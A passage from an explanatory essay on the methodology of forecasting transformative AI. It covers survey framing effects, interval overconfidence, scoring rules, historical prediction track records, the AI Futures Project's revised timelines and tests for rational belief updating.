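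An incomplete list is less of a problem for scenarios, because their probabilities don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a missing scenario doesn't distort the others. Writing scenarios can also help reveal what a list has left out. Steele and Stefánsson describe scenario planning as, among other things, a technique for coping with limited awareness. If the factors that planners combine cover the full range of what could happen, anything they learn later will only add detail within that range.

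The technique fails when an important factor was missing from the start. Four AI scenarios that combined fast or slow progress with strict or loose regulation would look thorough even if they all assumed a steady supply of computer chips. Ord suggests that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its biggest source of chips. Planners who had overlooked this could add a fifth scenario without changing the other four, whereas Hanna would have to redraw her curve.

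## How the wording of a question changes the date people give

Hanna's curve is meant to report beliefs she already holds, so the way the question is asked shouldn't change it. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tested whether this was true of AI researchers. In October 2023 they wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and offered them $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

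That response rate is fairly typical for such a large survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views on timelines had little extra reason to answer. Fewer than 8% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when machines would match humans. The dates respondents gave are now three years old and mostly of historical interest, but how much those dates depended on the wording of the question is a more lasting finding.

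### Thirty per cent within 20 years, or fifty

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the researchers defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when anyone would adopt it. A random half of the respondents gave probabilities for three dates, while the rest gave dates for three probabilities. In the nearly identical 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022), one form asks how likely it is that HLMI exists in 20 years, and the other asks how many years the respondent expects until "a 50% probability of HLMI existing".

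Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023.

| Asked for a probability | Median answer | Asked for a wait | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 10% | Until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| HLMI within 20 years | 30% | Until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| HLMI within 40 years | 50% | Until a 90% chance | 50 years |

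Grace and colleagues split researchers at random into two groups. They asked one group how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and the typical answer was 30%. They asked the other when the chance would reach 50%, and the typical answer was 20 years. Because the split was random, differences of opinion can't explain the gap. In the curves they fitted to the answers, the 50% point was 34 years away (2057) for people who gave probabilities and 17 years away (2040) for people who gave dates.

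The gap between framings for HLMI was slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years that Sarma and colleagues estimated for the effect of framing. It was also larger than the differences between groups of researchers. Those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others, and neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect.

The same thing happened when respondents forecast the automation of a single ordinary job, retail sales, so the vagueness of "every task" doesn't seem to be the cause. The median person asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance. Among people asked for the year with a 50% chance, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

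One possible explanation is that asking for the date with a 90% chance suggests that there is such a date. Respondents could write "never", but only by rejecting the question's premise. Someone asked about the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years can answer 0% each time. *Imprecise Probability I* offers another possible explanation, that people have several curves in mind and the two questions draw answers from opposite ends of the range. A researcher whose curves had medians from 20 to 40 years could then have given either of the typical answers.

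Framing can move probabilities even further than dates. It changed college graduates' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000. Grace, in *FAQ*, doubts that errors of that size affect her own survey, where the median risk of extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%. She argues that somebody who meant one in a million would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. But she lists the inconsistency between framings among the survey's most serious limitations.

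A single probability is also compatible with a wide range of medians. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 20% chance within 20 years. If the chance is the same every year, it is about 1.1% a year, and the median wait is 20 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 62 years. Asked directly for the year with a 50% chance, the same researcher might say 30 years from now. The two answers are compatible only if the yearly chance rises to an average of about 4.6% in years 21 to 30. A researcher who expects progress to speed up might accept that, but one who has never considered it may have given two inconsistent forecasts. A reader who sees only the first answer and assumes a constant yearly chance would put the median about three decades later than the researcher did.

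### How three answers become one date

Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, a date that none of their questions mentioned. They fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. A gamma curve starts at zero and has a long right tail, and two numbers determine its shape and how far it stretches. They chose the curve whose probabilities were closest to the person's answers, measured by squared error. They then averaged the curves' probabilities for each year and found the year when the average reached 50%.

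A gamma curve can closely fit the typical answers of 5, 20 and 50 years, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. Other people's answers fit badly, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every answer exactly, the overall result hardly changed.

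The mix of question forms mattered more. Grace and colleagues combined answers from 875 people who gave dates and 837 who gave probabilities. If they had used only one form, they would have reported either 2040 or 2057, and few readers would have known that the other form would have given a different answer.

The year with a 50% chance of HLMI was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 13 years in little more than a year. Between 2016 and 2022 it had moved by only one year. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both used both question forms, so any bias from the wording should largely cancel out when we compare them. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the shift as noise, even though the two forms gave dates 17 years apart. Among people who gave dates, the typical 50% year moved about 12 years closer. Even the people who gave probabilities in 2023 expected a shorter wait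 than the whole 2022 sample had. So repeating a question word for word seems to be a good way to learn which way opinion is moving, even if the wording makes it hard to say what date researchers believe in.

### Every task or every job

Grace and colleagues asked 774 of the respondents about the full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents' forecast gave a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116, 69 years after the equivalent date for HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The FAOL date had been 2164 in the 2022 survey, and the gap between the FAOL and HLMI dates was more than sixty years in all three surveys.

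Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a later date. But the instructions for both the FAOL and HLMI questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have misread the FAOL question in the same way. The HLMI question also included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, which the FAOL question did not. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. This may well have led them to give a later year for the automation of all occupations.

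The 2116 date also relies more on the fitted curves. People who gave probabilities for FAOL were asked about no more than 50 years ahead, and their median answer for 50 years was only 10%. For most of them, the year with a 50% chance comes from extending a curve well beyond their answers.

Adamczewski thinks HLMI and FAOL are close enough to count as two wordings of one question. Giving them equal weight, he reports that the median expert sees a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He would rather publish those two dates than the median, which in his analysis is 2073. He worries that separate results let readers pick the one they like, and he found some evidence of this. Of seven academic works that cited either date, six gave only the one for HLMI. Publishing two dates is good advice, but I'm less sure about merging the questions. Readers who see only 2073 can't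 tell that the separate answers were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, and a gap that large is a reason to be wary of both.

More recent surveys have used narrower definitions. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. Of the experts and superforecasters who took part, 264 had also answered the panel's first survey in 2025.

| | HLMI (2023) | FAOL (2023) | AGI (2026) |
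|---|---|---|---|
| Work the machines can do | Every task | Every occupation | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Human standard | Human workers | Human workers | The 90th-percentile professional, as of 2025 |
| Cost | Less than human workers | Less than human workers | Up to five times as much as human labour |
| What has to happen | It becomes feasible | It becomes feasible | The system is on sale, and most of the panel agrees that it is AGI |
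| Assumption | No major disruption to science | None stated | It happens before 2100 |
| Median date | 2047 | 2116 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The two 2047 forecasts in the table are for different things. HLMI includes plumbing and surgery, but the institute's definition of AGI does not.

The experts' overall 50% point is later than 2050, because the median expert gave only an 80% chance that the 2026 question's assumption would hold. If it holds, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance on 2065 or earlier. If we treat these answers as one person's and multiply by 0.8, the chances become 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and the overall 50% point falls at about 2057. The definition of AGI is also not quite settled, because a footnote in the same announcement describes it as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work, a higher standard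 than the 90th percentile.

Forecasts can use the same term for different things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the term HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the median answer in its online survey the year before was 2030. The 17-year difference from 2047 can't all be due to the word "cognitive", because the two surveys asked different people at different times. In the 2022 extinction tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 of AI that could fully substitute for human labour or have a comparably profound effect. Those answers could both be sensible, since the second event is much more demanding.

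### Intervals that miss too often

The form of a question affects the width of a forecast as well as its date. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people for high and low estimates of quantities they could have looked up in an almanac. People were supposed to be 98% sure that the truth lay between their two estimates, but it fell outside 42.6% of the time. In another group, the miss rate fell from 34% to 19% after the researchers scored people's answers and explained the problem at length, still well above the intended 2%.

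Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people's intervals were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be. If errors follow a bell curve, an 80% interval that narrow will contain the truth about 39% of the time. People did better when asked separately for a low and a high estimate than when asked for a range, and better still when also asked for a middle estimate. This is probably because each question makes people think again about what they know, while someone asked for a range starts from one guess and adds a bit on either side.

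By that standard, asking AI researchers for separate dates for 10%, 50% and 90% was a fairly good form of question. But Soll and Klayman also found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers and said how sure they were. Asking for the chance of HLMI within 20 years is similar, because the respondent only has to judge whether it will come before or after a given date. This may be a reason to prefer the survey's probability questions. They also produced the wider spread in the table of raw answers, where people asked for probabilities gave HLMI only a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for dates reached 90% at 50 years.

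These experiments used questions with known answers, and nobody knows how well the results apply to forecasts of transformative AI. The errors could be larger, because people who forecast AI decades ahead never get the feedback that helped Alpert and Raiffa's group. Hanna's 80% interval, from late 2029 to the start of 2063, looks wide but could still be too narrow, since many of the intervals in the experiments also looked wide to the people who gave them.

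### Round numbers and unspoken ranges

All the median answers about HLMI are round numbers, and a rounded answer can stand for a range of figures. If a researcher who rounds to the nearest ten gives a 30% chance of HLMI within 20 years, the unrounded figure could be anywhere from 25% to 35%. Assuming the chance is the same every year, 25% implies a median wait of 48 years and 35% implies 32 years. Rounding one answer can therefore hide a 16-year difference, which is about as large as the effect of framing.

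An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because people sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999, *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*). The median probability given for HLMI within 40 years was exactly 50%, and some of the people who gave that answer may have meant only that they didn't know.

For *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari asked older Americans how likely they were to develop dementia, and whether they had an exact probability or a range in mind. Nearly half had a range in mind, and almost a third of those with an exact probability had rounded it.

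Neither form of the AI survey let people answer with a range. A researcher who thought the chance of HLMI within 20 years was between 10% and 50% had to pick a single number, which counted the same as everyone else's. AI researchers are more used to probabilities than most people, so fewer of them may think in ranges, but this would be easy to check. A survey could accept ranges and average the lower and upper ends separately. If three people answered 20%, 10–50% and 30–60%, the result would be a range from 20% to about 43%. This would look less impressive than a single number, but readers could see how much of the apparent precision came from the questionnaire.

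### Asking more carefully

People who need expert judgments in fields with little data, such as conservation and public health, have developed procedures to reduce these problems. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them. IDEA stands for "investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate".

A facilitator gives a group of experts a carefully defined question. Each expert researches it and privately gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how likely the interval is to contain the truth. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ and whether everyone understood the question the same way. The experts then answer again in private. They don't have to agree, and the facilitator averages their second answers.

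Asking people to state their own confidence in an interval, rather than asking for an 80% interval, seems to reduce overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested this with health experts and ecologists in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*. When adjusted to a common confidence level of 80%, the experts' intervals contained the truth about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than most results with intervals at a preset confidence level.

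The adjustment needs care when the question is about AI. Suppose Hanna says that transformative AI could plausibly take anywhere from 2 to 30 years, with a best guess of 10, and that she is 60% confident in this interval. To get an 80% interval, the usual method would multiply the distances from her best guess by 80/60. The upper end would move to about 37 years, but the lower end would fall eight months in the past. If the facilitator stretches the distances on a logarithmic scale instead, the interval runs from 1.2 to 43 years. Hanna should see the result before anyone publishes it, since she never gave either figure.

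A procedure like this could fix several problems in the AI surveys. Discussion would probably have revealed whether people thought FAOL required adoption. Experts would also have more time. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who write out their reasons, spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to Murphy and colleagues, compared with about 16 minutes for the survey of AI researchers. However, discussion can't supply missing evidence, and it may strengthen a bias that the whole group shares. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers the organisers already know. To use it for AI timelines, somebody would have to show that doing well on those questions is related to skill at forecasting transformative AI.

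A facilitator could also ask the same person both forms of the question. Grace and colleagues gave each respondent only one form throughout, to avoid confusion, so nobody had to reconcile a 30% chance within 20 years with a 50% chance within the same 20 years. An expert who gave both answers would have to change at least one to make the final forecast coherent, but the change wouldn't show which original answer was closer to the truth.

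## How AI forecasts have scored, and what scores can show

Once an outcome is known, forecasters use a scoring rule to compare how close different forecasts came to it. The rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Statisticians call a rule proper if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

### Three formulas

For a yes-or-no question, let *p* be the stated probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, also called the squared-error score, is (*p* − *x*)². The logarithmic score is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better in both cases.

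The squared error is proper because someone whose real credence is *q*, but who reports *p*, expects a score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Only the second term depends on the report, and it is smallest when the report is honest (*p* = *q*).

Suppose Hanna gives transformative AI a 46% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 and a colleague gives it 15%.

| | If AI arrives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
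| Hanna, squared error | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Colleague, squared error | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Hanna, logarithmic | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Colleague, logarithmic | 1.90 | 0.16 |

A single outcome will give one of them the better score, but it won't show who was the better forecaster. Even if Hanna's 46% is exactly right, her colleague has a 54% chance of scoring better than her.

The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. A squared error can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score for an event that happens is 4.6 if the forecaster gave it 1%, 13.8 at one in a million, and infinite at 0%. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, infer that a forecaster with only a vague idea of a small risk should report the higher end of the range. The mean, which they give in an endnote, is more accurate. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one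 in a million should report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure but 5,000 times the lower one. A forecaster can therefore publish an estimate of a very small risk that is far above some of the values they take seriously, without exaggerating.

An 80% interval for a date needs another formula. If the interval runs from year *l* to year *u* and AI arrives in year *t*, the score is

- *u* − *l* if *t* falls inside the interval
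- (*u* − *l*) + 10(*l* − *t*) if AI arrives too early
- (*u* − *l*) + 10(*t* − *u*) if it arrives too late.

The score is the interval's width in years plus ten times the number of years by which it misses, and lower is again better. The multiplier is ten because an 80% interval leaves a 10% chance at each end. Making the later end one year later adds one point for certain and removes ten if AI arrives after that, so it lowers the expected score if the forecaster thinks the chance of such a late arrival is above 10%. For an interval that leaves out a total probability of α, the multiplier is 2/α.

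| Year AI arrives | Score for 2027–2050 | Score for 2029–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 23 | 3 |
| 2034 | 23 | 23 |
| 2035 | 23 | 33 |
| 2060 | 123 | 283 |

The wide interval scores 23 wherever the truth falls inside it, so the narrow one does better only if transformative AI arrives between 2028 and 2033. Sometimes we can tell which interval will score better before AI arrives. For example, if 2034 ends without it, the wide interval will score better whenever it comes.

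These formulas can't score a scenario without numbers, because it has neither a probability nor a date range. Treating the whole scenario as a prediction with 100% probability would nearly always give it the worst possible score, since at least one detail almost always turns out wrong. People can grade a scenario's claims one by one, but the total depends on which claims they include and how they weight them.

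In August 2026, a grading of *AI 2027* by its writers put actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures they included and how they combined them. The blog Second Thoughts had objected that their earlier figure of 65% largely reflected things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the speed-up that AI gave to research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the graders replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. By November the same group thought that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Each of these grades may be fair, but none shows whether a reader in April 2025 should have given the scenario a 5% or a 40% chance of being roughly right.

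### How many questions it takes

A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so people look at track records. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no realistic track record could reveal that a forecaster overstates small risks. They base this on two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that the second never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic rule, and on the order of a trillion under the squared error.

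The number of questions needed is roughly 2.7 × *V*/*d*². Here *d* is the average gap between the two scores, *V* is the variance of that gap across questions, and 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the usual multiplier for 95%. The two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly on that one, so *d* is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the forecasters answer *different* questions, which makes *V* very large. One of them might happen to get easier questions or luckier outcomes, and this noise swamps the tiny gap. The variance is then about 0.5, and the formula gives about 2 billion questions. (Their hundred million leaves out constant factors, so it is only an order of magnitude.)

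If both forecasters answer the *same* questions, luck affects them equally and cancels out whenever they agree. The variance falls to about 0.000025 and the number of questions needed to about 108,000. Under squared error, the number needed falls from about 2 trillion to about 81,000, so the choice of scoring rule hardly matters.

Fewer than 108,000 questions would be enough, because the two forecasters agree on about 107,000 of them. An examiner could look only at the roughly 1,080 questions to which the cautious forecaster gave 1%. If those forecasts are right, about eleven of the events should happen, but only about five will. These figures are approximate because the formula assumes a bell curve, and five events are too few to fit one closely.

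Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events whose true probability is one in a million. If none of 300 independent events of this kind happens, the record counts against the forecaster, because at 1% each there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing none. If the forecaster had said one in ten thousand, the same test would take about 30,000 events. This weakens the claim that nobody can detect such errors, but the test can't be used on forecasts of human extinction through AI. Nobody has 300 independent questions that resemble it, and a forecaster who is careful about earthquakes might still exaggerate that risk.

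Most forecasts of transformative AI are far from 1%. If each event has a 50% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 30%, about 64 independent questions are enough to tell the two apart under the logarithmic rule, and about 68 under squared error. With 64 questions, the first forecaster scores better if at least 26 of the events happen. If Hanna's 46% is correct, telling it apart from her colleague's 15% would take between 23 and 28 questions like the one about 2035.

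If a forecasting website asked 64 questions about AI, the answers wouldn't be independent. A new training method that works well may improve models at mathematics, programming and office work at the same time. When every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, *n* questions contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 64 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. The equivalent number stays below ten however many questions the website adds, and the better forecaster gets the better score only about three times in four.

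### Old predictions of AI

People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, so some of their dates have already passed. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a collection of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave some kind of date. Armstrong reduced each of these to one year, using the middle of a range or, if the predictor had given one, the date with a 50% chance. This made the predictions comparable but removed the probabilities that a scoring rule would need.

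Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. One cynical explanation is that a date in this range makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is unlikely to be proved wrong during the predictor's career. The data gave little support to another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan the researchers could estimate chose a date within five years of its end. AI Impacts later traced the paper's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, to a spreadsheet error.

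Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala noticed that these had clustered around much the same number of years ahead as the rest, and suspected that newer predictions suffered from the same biases. That may be right, but the fifteen failures are little help in judging whether people generally expected AI too soon. All the later dates were still open, and until human-level AI arrives, no prediction of its date can come true and only those that were too early can be proved wrong.

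The spread between predictions is better evidence of a problem, because gaps of fifty years were common and at least some of the predictors had to be far off. Another problem is the repeated answer of about twenty years. Someone who gives that answer every year will be right exactly once, so it is nearly useless as a forecast.

In 2023, Philip Tetlock and several colleagues scored long-range forecasts on subjects other than AI. Experts had given probabilities in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. Expertise can therefore help over decades, but the researchers had deliberately chosen things that change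 slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance. AI has changed quickly, and nobody knows whether an AI researcher's advantage would last as long.

Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, to score distant forecasts before the outcome is known. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it worked as well as ordinary scoring in some practical tests, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. It relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth when they try harder, and having no easier way to guess one another's answers. The second condition is hard to meet for AI timelines, because anyone can look up the last survey's median and repeat it.

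### Eighteen months of forecasts, by group

More short-term forecasts of AI progress are now coming due. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review includes his own forecasts, some of which he made as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

| Question | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
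| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
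| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's forecasts for the two tests in the table were already higher than most people's. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems with a million-dollar reward, by the end of 2027.

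AI has not outpaced every forecast. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected it to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

The rows of the table are far from independent. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last. His forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the earlier, slower one, so one mistake about the trend explains several of his misses. He also misread the shape of the curve. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

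The timing of the review creates another bias, opposite to the one in Armstrong and Sotala's data, because scoring forecasts before their deadlines reveals those that were too low first. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already have been too low, as the superforecasters' revenue forecast was, but a forecast that looked too high still had two months to come true.

Todd compared middle estimates with outcomes and did not apply a scoring rule to everyone's probabilities. He also checked the intervals for five of his own forecasts. Three contained the outcome or seemed on course to, and two were much too slow. If these were 80% intervals and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five about 26% of the time. The misses on those two tests therefore aren't strong evidence that his intervals were generally too narrow.

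The choice of measure could even reverse the result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google and found that influential forecasts, including *AI 2027*, had greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could reliably finish also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Todd and Naam can both be right, because benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and AI might improve on those much faster than on ordinary work. Transformative AI depends on ordinary work, so Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that people who underestimated benchmark scores also expected transformation too late.

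### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project publishes new forecasts every few months, so its record is unusually easy to follow. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the start of very rapid AI-driven progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode (the single year he thought most likely) and partly because changing the story would have been annoying.

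In December 2025, the group replaced its forecasting model. The new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assigned a smaller effect to AI's help with research before that point. The group then moved its dates earlier. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians for the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

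| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | AI learned to complete longer programming tasks sooner than expected |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two new methods, based on programmers' speed and company revenue |

In April, for instance, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of these tasks from 5.5 months to 4. He also decided that an automated coder would need to complete tasks that take a person one year, not three.

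The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 80% intervals for the August forecasts, so people will be able to score them. Kokotajlo's interval ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070, and Brendan Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050. If an automated coder arrives in January 2028, their scores will be about 3, 43 and 23, where lower is better. Kokotajlo will have the best score if it arrives by early 2032, and the worst if it arrives after April 2034. But the group chose to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, nobody will be able to score these forecasts without guessing what would have happened otherwise. Earlier forecasts didn't make clear whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so part of the change between April and August may come from a change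 in the question.

The largest surprise came in November from four researchers whom METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had sent to work at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

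From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup that Kokotajlo had given less than a 4% chance in his August forecast. Adding 80% of the index's extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. All of the update's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" that could replace a company's whole human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI down. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying his own median for this had been about 2030.

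Events given a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so one such surprise doesn't prove the group's model wrong. It is still strong evidence against the model if a plausible alternative gave the result a much higher probability. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the group's model and 20% confident in an alternative that gave a speed-up this large a 40% chance. The result is ten times as likely under the alternative, so their confidence in the group's model should fall to about 29%. The group also treated the result as a failure and began looking for what had gone wrong.

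The calculation assumes that the speed-up of 1.7 is real, but nobody measured it directly. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies a speed-up from AI of between 1.24 and 2.6. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own reservations that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which might exaggerate real improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. Outsiders can't easily judge these points because Anthropic removed most of the important evidence from the public version of the report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was "missing too much" to settle the matter.

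The new dates also relied partly on the model that had just failed. For one estimate, the group kept only the model's simulated futures that matched the new speed-up, and these gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Fewer than one in 25 of Kokotajlo's August simulations had reached that speed, so the estimate came from outcomes that the model's makers had thought very unlikely. Simpler methods, such as extending recent trends, gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They support the direction of the change, but several use the same METR estimate.

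### A test for changes of mind

Coherent forecasters have to change their minds when they learn something, so revisions like these don't prove incompetence, although critics sometimes treat them as proof of it. Forecasters can still revise too much or too little, and *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test for this that requires no knowledge of the evidence they saw.

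One measure sums the squared changes in a forecaster's probability for one event, from the first forecast until the outcome is known. If the first probability is *p*, a coherent forecaster should expect this sum to be *p*(1 − *p*).

Hanna gives a 25% chance that two fair coins will both land heads. If the first coin lands tails, her probability falls to 0, a squared change of 0.0625. If it lands heads, her probability rises to 50%, and the second coin then moves it to either 0 or 100%. Those two squared changes are 0.0625 and 0.25, which add up to 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

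The rule holds for any event because a coherent forecaster's present probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold next. As a result, each change raises the average *square* of the probability by the average squared change. The square starts at *p*². The final probability is 1 or 0, each of which equals its own square, so the average square ends at the average final probability, which is *p*. The squared changes must therefore add up to *p* − *p*² on average.

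In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so the expected sum of squared changes in his probability was 0.25. Even a move to 90% after the November news would have added only 0.16. A jump of that size is well within what a coherent forecaster should expect over the life of a question, though it may look erratic.

One person's forecasts about a single event can fail the test only if they swing a great deal. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that the sum of squared changes has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is nearer 1.31. A swing of twenty percentage points adds 0.04 to the sum. A forecaster who moved between 40% and 60% every quarter would need about eight years to pass even the lower limit. It is impossible to show from a single question that someone changed too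 little, since the evidence might have arrived in many tiny pieces.

The test is much more powerful with many questions. When Augenblick and Rabin applied it to over 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, the forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People who changed their minds too much about one event tended to do so about others. In their model, forecasts move too much when people overreact to news or neglect what they already knew, and too little when people underreact or are biased towards their first impression. Nobody can yet say which of these faults an AI forecaster has, because few publish probabilities for the same events often enough.

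Changes in a predicted date show even less. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average dates, however erratic, could come from a coherent forecaster if we don't know how uncertain the forecaster was. Medians can even drift in a direction the forecaster foresaw. Hanna's median is the end of 2036. If five years pass without transformative AI and she learns nothing else, her median should move to the summer of 2040. It moves only because she has ruled out the years that have passed, though someone tracking her medians might accuse her of always pushing the date back.

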